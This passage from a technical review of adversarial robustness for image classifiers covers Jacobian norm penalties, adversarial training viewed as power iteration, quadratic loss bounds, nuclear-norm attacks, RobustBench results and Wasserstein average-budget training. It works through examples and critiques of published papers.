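The learner can penalise sensitivity regardless of the network's confidence by using the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the image. A small Euclidean perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by about $J\delta$, whose length is at most $\varepsilon\sigma(J)$, where $\sigma$ is the spectral norm. The gradient of the loss is $J^\top(p-y)$, with $y$ now written as a vector that has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its length is at most $\sqrt2\,(1-p_y)\,\sigma(J)$, so a small $\sigma(J)$ implies a small gradient, but a small gradient does not imply a small $\sigma(J)$.

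The Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F$ is one of two common substitutes for $\sigma(J)$. Roth and colleagues mistakenly describe it as the sum of the singular values. For ten classes, $J$ has at most ten nonzero singular values, so $\|J\|_F$ is at most $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times $\sigma(J)$.

The other substitute is the product of the layers' spectral norms. Take a network whose units are ReLUs, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. At any given image, each layer of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix $\Phi$ of ones and zeros, and

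$$J=W_L\Phi_{L-1}W_{L-1}\cdots\Phi_1W_1 .$$

No $\Phi$ can lengthen a vector, and the spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms, so $\sigma(J)\le\prod_\ell\sigma(W_\ell)$.

Now take a two-layer linear network with

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad J=W_2W_1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The "image" $x=(1,0.5)$ has logits $(4,1)$, so the margin is 3 if the first class is correct. The Euclidean budget is 0.5. A change of length $r$ in the logits can reduce the margin by at most $\sqrt2\,r$, so each norm gives a guaranteed margin and an upper bound on the loss.

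| Measure of sensitivity | Value | Guaranteed margin | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact worst case | – | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Spectral norm of $J$ | 4 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Frobenius norm of $J$ | 4.47 | −0.16 | 0.78 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 8 | −2.66 | 2.72 |

Only the spectral norm of $J$ is small enough to guarantee that the prediction can't change. The product of the layers' spectral norms is loose because the two layers stretch different directions most. Such mismatches multiply in a deep network. If each of ten layers inflated the bound by half, the product would be about 58 times too large. The product can still be smaller than the Frobenius norm of $J$. If both layers are the $2\times2$ identity matrix, the spectral norm and the product are both 1, and the Frobenius norm is 1.41.

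For a nonlinear network, the two norms of $J$ describe behavior only near the clean image. For example, $100\max(0,\,x-1)$ has derivative zero at $x=0.9$, but a shift of 0.2 changes its value from 0 to 10. Of the three measures, only the product of the layers' norms always gives an upper bound on the change in output. But it also includes sensitivity in regions that contain no images. Roth and colleagues point out that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply in the empty space between classes. A global penalty would discourage those sharp changes even though they do no harm.

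All three measures include a part irrelevant to classification, because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. In the example, subtracting the mean logit from both outputs turns $J$ into $\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-2&1\end{pmatrix}$, whose spectral and Frobenius norms are both 3.16. Both bounds then equal the exact worst case. For two classes, Guo and colleagues compare a penalty on $\|J\|_F^2$ with one on half the squared length of $w$, which is what remains of $\|J\|_F^2$ after this subtraction. The two penalties gave small networks similar robustness against four attacks, averaged over ten runs.

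### Adversarial training as power iteration

The spectral norm of $J$ is the tightest of the three, but a learner can't afford to build $J$ and decompose it for every image. Power iteration finds the norm without doing so. Starting from a random direction $v$ in the space of images, it alternates between two steps:

$$u\leftarrow\frac{Jv}{\|Jv\|_2},\qquad v\leftarrow\frac{J^\top u}{\|J^\top u\|_2}.$$

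Computing $Jv$ takes a forward pass through the network, and computing $J^\top u$ takes a backward pass. Each round increases the share of $v$ that points along the direction of greatest stretch. In the example with singular values 4 and 2, starting from $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the estimate $\|Jv\|_2$ rises from 3.16 to 3.91 after one round and 3.99 after two.

Roth and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a form of projected gradient ascent does exactly the same computation as power iteration. Their adversary maximises the distance $\|f(x')-f(x)\|_2$ between the logits of the perturbed image $x'$ and those of the clean image $x$. The gradient of this distance at $x'$ is $J^\top u$, where $u$ is the direction in which the logits have moved so far.

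The budget must lie inside a single linear region, meaning no perturbation within it switches any ReLU on or off. The Jacobian is then constant, so the logits change by exactly $J(x'-x)$.

The step size must also go to infinity. A huge step outweighs the previous position, so after the projection the new image is $x+\varepsilon v$, where $v$ is $J^\top u$ scaled to length one. The logits have then moved by $\varepsilon Jv$, and the direction of $Jv$ is the next $u$. These are the two steps of power iteration. If the search finds the maximum, the training objective is

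$$L(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2=L(x)+\lambda\varepsilon\,\sigma(J),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the adversarial term. As with whole-matrix budgets in linear regression, the adversary has become a norm penalty. The penalty is data-dependent because $J$ differs from image to image.

The theorem also covers budgets in the $\ell_1$ and max-norms, and logit distances in all three norms. The induced norm $\|J\|_{p\to q}$ then replaces $\sigma(J)$, and the two steps of the iteration use different scalings. For example, with a max-norm budget, $v$ becomes the vector of signs of $J^\top u$. Computing some of these norms, including $\infty\to2$, is NP-hard, so in those cases the theorem guarantees only that the two procedures take the same steps, and both can stop at the same local maximum.

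The worst perturbation also depends on the adversary's loss. In the two-layer network, moving the first feature by 0.5 in either direction changes the logits most, but this lowers the margin from 3 to 1 in one direction and raises it to 5 in the other. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy would instead shift both features and reduce the margin to 0.76. An operator-norm penalty therefore also discourages changes that make the correct class more certain.

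Roth and colleagues show on CIFAR-10 that such a penalty can still work well in practice. They compared standard training, adversarial training, the data-dependent spectral penalty and a penalty on the layers' spectral norms. The adversary used cross-entropy, ten steps and a finite step size, so the experiments test the correspondence outside the theorem's exact conditions. For a fair comparison, they tuned the penalties until accuracy on clean images was close to that of adversarial training.

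| Network and training | Euclidean budget | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7-layer network, standard | – | 93.5% |
| 7-layer network, adversarial | 1.75 | 83.6% |
| 7-layer network, data-dependent spectral penalty | 1.75 | 84.6% |
| 7-layer network, layers' spectral norms | – | 81.5% |
| Wide residual network, standard | – | 96.3% |
| Wide residual network, adversarial | 1.75 | 91.8% |
| Wide residual network, data-dependent spectral penalty | 1.75 | 91.3% |

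Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty gave about the same accuracy under attack across perturbation sizes. The penalty on the layers' norms lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and made the network hardly more robust than standard training did. Using ten rounds of power iteration per update instead of one did not change this penalty's results. Adversarial training and the corresponding operator-norm penalty also gave similar results under a max-norm budget of 8/255, with clean accuracies of 82.9% and 83.0%.

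Further measurements support the proposed mechanism. The attack's perturbations pointed mostly along the singular vectors with the largest singular values, and both adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty made these singular values much smaller. The linear approximation stayed accurate up to about the perturbation size used in training for both kinds of robust network, but broke down at much smaller perturbations for the standard network. The theorem therefore probably describes the end of adversarial training better than its beginning, when the network is less close to linear.

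Roth and colleagues find that the penalty takes as much computation as adversarial training with the same number of steps. They also use power iteration to explain why methods that take less computation tend to fail. A gradient penalty or a one-step attack corresponds to a single backward pass from the direction $p-y$, which is usually far from the leading singular vector. For the same reason, they expect a Frobenius penalty to do worse than a spectral one, but they don't test it.

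### A quadratic bound on the cross-entropy

Many researchers have nevertheless tried to make one-step training work, because it is much faster. It typically fails through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate under the one-step attack used in training but loses its robustness to stronger ones. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, *SORA* (2026) reports that a network trained with the one-step method N-FGSM classified 74.9% of clean images correctly but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. SORA's one-step method reached 35.5% under the same attack.

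You and Lee change the loss that the learner minimises but keep the same attack. Let $d=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ be the change in the logits. The derivation has four steps.

1. As a function of the logits, the cross-entropy is $-z_y+\ln\sum_ke^{z_k}$. Its gradient is $p-y$.
2. Its second-derivative matrix has diagonal entries $p_k-p_k^2$ and off-diagonal entries $-p_jp_k$.
3. The absolute entries of row $k$ add up to $2p_k(1-p_k)$, which is at most $\tfrac12$. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix never exceeds its largest absolute row sum, so it is also at most $\tfrac12$.
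4. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$L(x+\delta)\ \le\ L(x)+d\cdot(p-y)+\tfrac14\|d\|_2^2 ,$$

with $p$ taken at the clean image.

The constant $\tfrac14$ can't be smaller, because the eigenvalue reaches $\tfrac12$ when two classes have probability one half each. The bound limits the curvature of the cross-entropy as a function of the logits, which is the same for every network. So, unlike the theorem on power iteration, it does not require the network to be linear near the image.

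The quadratic term has the same form as the squared data-dependent spectral penalty. Within a linear region, it equals $\tfrac14\|J\delta\|_2^2$, which is at most $\tfrac14\varepsilon^2\sigma(J)^2$. Unlike the gradient penalty, it therefore keeps penalising sensitivity when the network is confident.

For the two-layer network and the perturbation that maximises the cross-entropy, the three terms are 0.05, 0.11 and 0.85, so the bound is 1.00, while the true loss is 0.38. Most of the gap arises because the bound uses the largest possible curvature, although the curvature is small where the network is confident.

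The inequality bounds the loss only at the perturbation the learner plugs in. If an attack failed completely and returned $\delta=0$, the bound would be 0.05, well below the robust loss of 0.38. To bound the robust loss, the learner would have to maximise the right-hand side over all perturbations within the budget, which gives about 1.14 in this example. You and Lee keep the existing attacks, so their objective is an upper bound on the loss under each attack but not necessarily on the robust loss.

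One of the two training schedules uses the bound throughout, and the other shifts gradually from the bound to the ordinary adversarial loss. The table shows accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The method in the first row uses ten attack steps, and the others use one.

| Attack used in training | Ordinary loss | Bound throughout | Bound phased out |
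|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 81.53 / 48.33 | 80.24 / 49.91 | 82.78 / 49.02 |
| N-FGSM (strong noise before the step) | 81.21 / 45.17 | 80.76 / 47.00 | 80.77 / 46.60 |
| FGSM-CKPT (tries several step lengths) | 90.02 / 37.22 | 87.63 / 41.53 | 88.56 / 39.85 |
| FGSM-PGI (starts from stored perturbations) | 81.48 / 48.41 | 80.45 / 48.35 | 81.56 / 48.58 |
| FGSM-RS (random start) | 84.32 / 43.34 | 71.13 / 38.48 | 72.90 / 39.31 |

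The bound usually improves robustness modestly and lowers clean accuracy slightly, and it adds 0.12 to 0.3 hours of training. With FGSM-RS, however, both robust and clean accuracy fall. You and Lee attribute this to poor perturbations, which lead the bound to smooth the network in the wrong places. This fits the limitation above, since how informative the bound is depends on the attack that supplies the perturbation.

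The gain shrinks as the budget grows, from 2.1 points at 4/255 to 0.7 points at 16/255 with ten-step training and the bound used throughout. This is expected because the slack in the quadratic term tends to grow with the change in the logits. The bound reduces clean accuracy more on harder data. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, training with the bound and then phasing it out raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 25.7% to 27.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 58.6% to 53.0%.

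Some inconsistencies make the smaller gains hard to trust. You and Lee report N-FGSM at a budget of 8/255 in two tables with apparently the same setup, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 45.2% in one and 49.0% in the other. This difference is larger than the gain from the bound in either table. For Tiny ImageNet, all five accuracies with the bound are identical for two different training methods, N-FGSM and ELLE-A, which looks like a copying error. The tables also don't include the spread over repeated runs.

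TRADES, an older method that penalises changes in the predicted probabilities under attack, reached 50.2% in the same CIFAR-10 comparison. This is slightly above the best result with the bound, although TRADES took 3.5 hours to train instead of 2.6. The bound therefore improves several existing methods with little extra computation, but it does not clearly beat the best penalty of a similar kind.

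One-step training has continued to improve in other ways. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a one-step method that outperforms two ten-step methods on CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the computation. In that comparison, the ten-step methods reach 54.8% and 56.4% accuracy under a ten-step attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

### Nuclear-norm budgets and the Frank-Wolfe step

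The budgets so far treat an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image is also a matrix of pixels, so the adversary's budget can instead limit a matrix norm of each image's perturbation. *Trace-Norm Adversarial Examples* (Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang, 2020) uses the nuclear norm, which favours low-rank perturbations.

Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, arranged as a matrix. The dual of the nuclear norm is the spectral norm, so to first order a budget of radius $\rho$ raises the loss by $\rho\,\sigma(G)$. The adversary reaches this with the rank-one matrix $\rho\,u_1v_1^\top$, where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the singular vectors that belong to the largest singular value. For the matrix used earlier to compare norms,

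$$G=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_1v_1^\top\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.22&0.22\\0.67&0.67\end{pmatrix},$$

and the inner product of the two is 6.71, the spectral norm of $G$.

Projected gradient ascent is awkward under this budget. Finding the nearest perturbation of nuclear norm $\rho$ means computing all the singular values, subtracting the same amount from each and setting any negative results to zero. That takes a full singular value decomposition at every step. The Frank-Wolfe method, also called the conditional gradient method, needs only the leading pair of singular vectors:

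1. Compute the gradient $G$ at the current perturbed image.
2. Find its leading singular vectors and form $S=\rho\,u_1v_1^\top$.
3. Replace the perturbation $\Delta$ with $(1-\gamma)\Delta+\gamma S$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Both $\Delta$ and $S$ lie in the nuclear-norm ball, and so does every weighted average of them, so the method stays within the budget without projection. Power iteration can find the singular vectors in step 2, but here it is applied to the gradient for one image instead of the Jacobian. If the perturbation starts at zero, it has rank at most $k$ after $k$ steps.

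The learner can choose $\gamma$ by trying several values. If the curvature of the loss is at most $H$, there is also the formula

$$\gamma=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\langle G,\,S-\Delta\rangle}{H\,\|S-\Delta\|_F^2}\Big).$$

The numerator is never negative, because $S$ has the largest inner product with $G$ of any matrix in the ball. Since the loss is not concave, the method can still stop at a local maximum, so the result is again only a lower bound on the robust loss.

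Kazemi and colleagues define the matrix $S$ as a minimiser of the inner product, but the formula they give is for the maximiser. Their algorithm moves in the right direction only if $S$ is the maximiser.

They also consider a budget on the sum of the nuclear norms over separate parts of an image, such as its three colour channels. The best first-order response should spend the whole budget on the part whose gradient has the largest spectral norm, as the dual norm in their appendix implies, but the formula in their main text uses the largest nuclear norm instead. Suppose the gradients for two parts have singular values $(3,3)$ and $(4,0)$. The first has the larger nuclear norm, 6 compared with 4, but spending a budget of 1 on it raises the loss by 3, while spending it on the second raises the loss by 4.

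Pixel values must also stay between black and white. Kazemi and colleagues ignore this limit during the search and clip the final image, because the Frank-Wolfe step has no simple formula when both constraints apply. Clipping can push the perturbation over the budget, even though it only makes individual entries smaller. For example, a $2\times2$ perturbation with all entries equal to 0.1 has nuclear norm 0.2. If one of the pixels is already white, clipping sets its entry to zero and raises the nuclear norm to 0.224. The perturbation must then be shrunk to fit the original budget before its loss is a valid lower bound on the worst-case loss under that budget.

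### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table shows the most robust model for each benchmark as of July 2026. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes and larger photographs.

| Benchmark and budget | Under AutoAttack | Clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
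|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, max-norm 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, max-norm 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, max-norm 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The two CIFAR-10 rows differ in difficulty. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget of 0.5.

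*Auto-ART* (2026) lists scores on CIFAR-10 with the max-norm budget that rise from 43.2% for a fast training method from 2020 to 70.7% for a model from 2023. The results of around 50% in the comparison by You and Lee are far below the current best. A much larger wide residual network in their tests still reached at most 51.9%, so network size alone doesn't explain the gap. Extra training data may explain part of it. According to Bunzel, 26.5% of the robust models for this benchmark used additional data. All four leading entries apply a 2024 technique called MeanSparse to adversarially trained networks. No model on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect the latest progress.

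Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary models on clean images. The last column of the table overstates the gap, because the best ordinary models often have different architectures and more training data. Where Bunzel could find the clean accuracy of an ordinary model with the same architecture, the robust models were on average 4 points worse on CIFAR-10 with the Euclidean budget and 8 points worse with the max-norm budget. The average gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14 points on CIFAR-100.

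## Image classifiers with an average budget

The robust accuracies in the last section apply when every image has the same perturbation limit. Under an average budget, the adversary can leave some images unchanged and perturb others more. It doesn't need to perturb images that the network already misclassifies, and images near the decision boundary need only small perturbations.

Suppose ten images need max-norm changes of 2, 4, 6, ..., 20 (in units of 1/255) before a network misclassifies them. With a per-image budget of 8, the adversary can cause errors on the first four, so accuracy falls to 60%. If the budget instead limits the mean squared change to $8^2$, the squared changes can total 640 across the ten images. Errors on the first seven use $4+16+\dots+196=560$. The remaining 80 is 31% of the 256 needed for the eighth, so accuracy falls to 27%. (An adversary that moves probability mass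 may split an image like this. With whole images only, accuracy would be 30%.) *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that treats this as a fractional knapsack problem. Once the distances are known, the adversary solves it by attacking the images that need the smallest changes first.

Part of this difference comes from comparing budgets at the same radius. The four errors under the per-image budget would require only 120 units, which corresponds to an average budget of radius 3.5.

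A per-image budget suits an attacker who needs every image to pass inspection, for example by a reviewer who would notice a visible change. An average budget suits an attacker who has limited total resources and only wants to cause many errors. It also suits changes in conditions that affect images unevenly, such as fog or a new camera. It is less suitable when the attacker can change a few images so much that their original labels no longer apply.

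*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) also relates the average budget to performance on new data, because a training set lies within some Wasserstein distance of the distribution it came from. But as in regression, the bound on this distance shrinks very slowly in high dimension as the training set grows. For 50,000 images with 3,072 colour values each, the factor $50{,}000^{-1/3072}$ is 0.996, so the guarantee has little practical value.

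### A price per unit of squared movement

The dual of the Wasserstein problem charges the adversary a price $\gamma$ for movement and then finds the price that fits the budget. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, skip the second step. They fix the price in advance and minimise the average of

$$\phi_\gamma(x)=\max_{x'}\big[L(x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|_2^2\big].$$

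There is no longer a hard limit. The adversary moves an image until the extra loss no longer covers the cost.

This maximisation is easy when $\gamma$ is large enough. Suppose the second derivative of the loss with respect to the image is at most $H$ along every unit direction. The squared distance has second derivative 2 along each direction, so the expression in brackets has second derivative at most $H-2\gamma$. If $\gamma>H/2$, the expression is strongly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent approaches at a geometric rate. Sinha and colleagues require $\gamma\ge H$, which is stricter than necessary for the squared distance because their condition also covers transport costs with less curvature.

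The training loop is short.

1. Draw a training image.
2. Starting from the clean image, climb the gradient of the loss minus the transport cost. Sinha and colleagues take 15 steps.
3. Freeze the perturbed image and take an ordinary gradient step on the network's parameters.

Since the best reply is unique, Danskin's theorem gives the exact gradient, and the kinks discussed in the first section don't arise. For a loss that is also smooth in the parameters, Sinha and colleagues prove that the mean squared gradient of the objective decreases at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, down to a floor set by the accuracy of step 2. As usual for neural networks, the theorem guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the best network.

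### What happens when the price is too low

If an image has a clean margin of 5 and a perturbation of $\delta$ reduces the margin by $\delta$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{\delta-5})$. Its second derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the wrong class. This is at most $1/4$, so the penalised objective is strongly concave in $\delta$ whenever the coefficient on the $\delta^2$ penalty exceeds $1/8$.

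| Price | Gradient ascent stops at | Value found | Best reply | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.007 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.007 | 12.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 25 | 7.50 |

At a penalty of $\gamma = 0.10$ the guarantee no longer applies, but ascent still finds the best perturbation for this image. At the same penalty, an image with a margin of 2.5 has two equally good perturbations, of sizes 0.72 and 4.28. For any penalty below $1/8$, such a tie occurs at a margin of $1/(4\gamma)$. For the image with margin 5, the tie occurs at $\gamma = 0.05$, and below that value ascent from the clean image stops at the wrong peak.

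The example also shows why a penalty on movement can't always replace a budget. As the penalty weight falls past 0.05, the adversary's best movement jumps from 0.07 to 9.93, and no weight makes a movement of 2 optimal. Suppose many images have this margin and the average budget has radius 2. The best adversary moves about 4% of the images by 9.93 and hardly moves the rest, which raises the mean loss to 0.21, compared with 0.05 if it moved every image by 2. The adversary can gain by treating identical examples differently here because cross-entropy is nearly flat at first and becomes steep near the decision boundary. It gained nothing by doing so under this budget with the squared loss in regression.

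### The certificate

For any price, duality gives an upper bound on the robust loss at every radius $\varepsilon$. Sinha and colleagues extend the bound from the training data to the true distribution. With high probability,

$$\text{worst expected loss}\ \le\ \gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_i\phi_\gamma(x_i)+\text{a statistical error term}.$$

Apart from the last term, the bound is exact when $\varepsilon^2$ equals the adversary's mean squared movement on the training data. The last term shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the network's complexity, and Sinha and colleagues concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses. They also give a version for a fixed set of test images, which does not need this statistical term. That version also covers per-image attacks of the same radius, since these satisfy the average budget.

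The certificate is valid only if the learner has found the true maximum. For the images with margin 5 and a radius of 2, the lowest penalty guaranteed to be safe, $1/8$, gives a bound of 0.51. A penalty of 0.05 gives 0.21, which is exact. At a penalty of 0.04, relying on gradient ascent would give $0.16+0.007\approx0.17$, which is below the true worst case. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each training image, but the curvature could be higher elsewhere along the adversary's path.

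A bound on the loss also limits the number of errors, because each error has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln2$. In the example, a worst-case loss of 0.21 means the error rate is at most 30%. The true worst-case error rate is 16%, since each error requires 25 units of squared movement and the budget averages 4 per image.

### The 2017 experiments and the small-budget objection

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, using a convolutional network with smooth ELU units in place of ReLUs. With the penalty weight they chose, the adversary's problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. They compared the method with ordinary training and three kinds of fixed-budget training, whose radius matched the root-mean-square size of the penalized adversary's perturbations. All the networks classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly.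 Under projected gradient attacks in the Euclidean norm and the max-norm, the network trained against the penalized adversary made the fewest errors. Its training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods of the time.

With the perturbation penalty halved, the inner maximization was no longer strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods became less clear. In a separate comparison, networks trained on max-norm perturbations resisted large attacks better, especially max-norm attacks.

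These results fit the main objection to the method, that its guarantee covers only small budgets and smooth networks. For ReLU networks the loss has corners, so no finite $H$ exists, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. For smooth networks a finite $H$ may exist but be impractically large. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out that computing a network's exact maximum slope is NP-hard and that upper bounds on it can be very loose, with a bound of about a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. Finding a tight bound on the curvature is generally no easier. They add that a penalty weight high enough to guarantee concavity keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that training is almost the same as ordinary training. In the margin example, with a penalty weight above $1/8$,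 the adversary changes the prediction only for images with a clean margin below 2.

Sinha and colleagues accept most of this. They reply that they aim to defend against imperceptible changes, that designers can replace ReLUs with smooth units, and that for large budgets their method is a heuristic like the others. They also doubt that large max-norm attacks are a useful target, since these can make images unrecognisable to people. They answer the smoothness objection better than the budget objection, because the guarantee requires a budget that is small relative to the network's curvature, and a change imperceptible to people can still be too large for it.

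Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested an adversary penalized for perturbation size as a heuristic on CIFAR-10. The attack in the table has a fixed Euclidean budget of 0.5 per image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1% | 0.2% | – |
| Fixed budget per image | 90.1% | 50.3% | 659 s |
| Price per squared movement | 90.1% | 48.9% | 1,320 s |
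| Price, with shared endpoints | 91.4% | 54.5% | 3,612 s |
| Price, with a learned adversary | 91.4% | 57.7% | 4,037 s |

Training against the adversary with a plain movement penalty takes twice as long as fixed-budget training and gives slightly less robustness to this attack, although the attack is per-image and so favours fixed-budget training. The last two rows are the paper's own methods. Both use a property of the optimal adversary, which is that swapping the perturbed versions of two images of the same class can't reduce the total movement. If it could, the adversary would gain by swapping them. One method therefore tries, for each image, the endpoints that ascent found for other images in the batch. The other trains a second network to produce the perturbations, and the network is built so that no such swap can reduce the total movement.

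Shared endpoints are a doubtful explanation for the gain on photographs. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 is only about 2/255 per colour value, far less than the usual difference between two photographs, so swaps should rarely help. The extra ascent steps may account for some of the gain. All these results are well below the RobustBench leader's 87.3% for this budget, though Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues were not trying to set a record.

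### A first-order formula for the average budget

Bai and colleagues keep the budget and simplify the loss instead. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the loss gradient at image $i$. Moving the image by $t_i$ in the best direction raises its loss by about $t_ig_i$. The adversary therefore maximises the mean of $t_ig_i$ while keeping the mean of $t_i^p$ at or below $\varepsilon^p$. Hölder's inequality gives

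$$\text{robust loss}=\text{clean loss}+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i^q\Big)^{1/q}+o(\varepsilon),\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1 .$$

For a per-image budget, $p=\infty$ and $q=1$, so the penalty is the mean gradient norm from the last section. For $p=2$, the penalty is the root-mean-square gradient norm, and the adversary moves each image a distance proportional to its gradient norm. The gradient norm here takes the place of the residual in regression. If the second derivative of the loss is at most $H$ in absolute value everywhere, the error of the formula for $p\ge2$ is at most $H\varepsilon^2/2$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) derives the same penalty from duality, also with an error proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ when $p>2$.

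Like gradient penalties, the formula underestimates the robust loss of confident networks. For the images with margin 5 and a radius of 2, it gives 0.02 for both budgets, while the true robust losses are 0.05 with the per-image budget and 0.21 with the average budget. Bai and colleagues found that the formula is inaccurate at 8/255 for most of the networks they tested. They also use it to estimate a lower bound on accuracy under attack, which takes less than 2 seconds per 100 images, compared with 3 to 39 minutes for AutoAttack. At 8/255, however, the estimated lower bound was higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks.

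The formula is more useful as a guide for an attack. Bai and colleagues repeat small steps in which each image moves in proportion to its current gradient norm, and shrink all perturbations by a common factor if the total exceeds the budget. With cross-entropy, most of the budget goes to images that the network already misclassifies. The gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class, so an image misclassified with 99% confidence moves 99 times as far as one classified correctly with 99% confidence, if their margins are equally sensitive. Bai and colleagues therefore use a loss that is zero for every misclassified image. For the others, it is minus the gap between the two largest logits, divided by the gap between the largest and the third largest.

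Averaged over networks on RobustBench with a max-norm budget of 8/255, accuracy is 57.7% under AutoAttack with the per-image budget. Under the average-budget attack, accuracy is 79.0% with the unmodified logit loss, which also rewards pushing misclassified images further, and 45.5% with the modified loss. The 2023 paper proposed two training methods based on the formula but did not test them.

### Fine-tuning against the average budget

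Bai, He and colleagues (2025) turned this attack into a training method in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*. They start from a network that already resists per-image attacks and fine-tune it with a variant of TRADES. The learner minimises the clean cross-entropy plus six times the cross-entropy between predictions for the clean and perturbed images. The adversary uses the modified logit loss and an average budget of 8/255 with $p=2$.

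An average budget is awkward for training in batches, because the right allowance for one image depends on all the others. For each batch, the learner therefore estimates the root-mean-square gradient norm $\Upsilon$ of the whole training set from a random 10% of it. If the batch's own value is $\Upsilon_B$, the batch gets the budget

$$\varepsilon_B=\varepsilon\,\frac{\Upsilon_B}{\Upsilon}.$$

A batch with gradients twice as large gets twice the budget. If the network stayed fixed and the estimates were exact, the squared budgets of equal-sized batches would average $\varepsilon^2$, as required.

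Five networks from RobustBench were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for up to 20 epochs, with 40,000 of the original training images used for training and 10,000 kept for validation. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning. Both attacks used 20 steps.

| Original training | Clean | Per-image attack | Average-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, no extra data | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
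| 2024, no extra data | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| 2020, extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 2023, 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 2023, 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Accuracy under the average-budget attack rose for all five networks. But each row is the best of eight configurations, apparently chosen by test accuracy, so the gain of about one point for the 2020 network may be due to selection.

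Twenty epochs is short compared with the original training, but each epoch takes a lot of computation. For a batch of 512 images, a 20-step attack needs about 10,000 image gradients, and estimating $\Upsilon$ from 4,000 images adds about 40%. With 20 million synthetic images, a 10% sample for each batch would contain 2 million images. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their sampling scheme would be infeasible at that scale.

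### Protection against the other budget

Training for a per-image budget protects much less against an average budget of the same radius, and the 2023 attack understates the difference. Le and colleagues search for the nearest misclassified version of each image. For each of the most likely wrong classes, they follow the gradient until the prediction changes, then bisect the last step to get closer to the boundary. They then allocate the budget as in the knapsack example. The table shows the accuracy of one ResNet-18 per data set, with max-norm budgets of 8/255 for the CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

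| Data set | Clean | Per-image, AutoAttack | Average, 2023 attack | Average, nearest-error search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 55.5% | 46.7% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 27.7% | 14.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 52.9% | 25.3% | 15.3% | 2.7% |

Much of the extra loss of accuracy comes from allocating the budget better. Optimising the allocation over points found with the 2023 attack already lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy from 46.7% to 31.4%. These points include larger perturbations refined by bisection.

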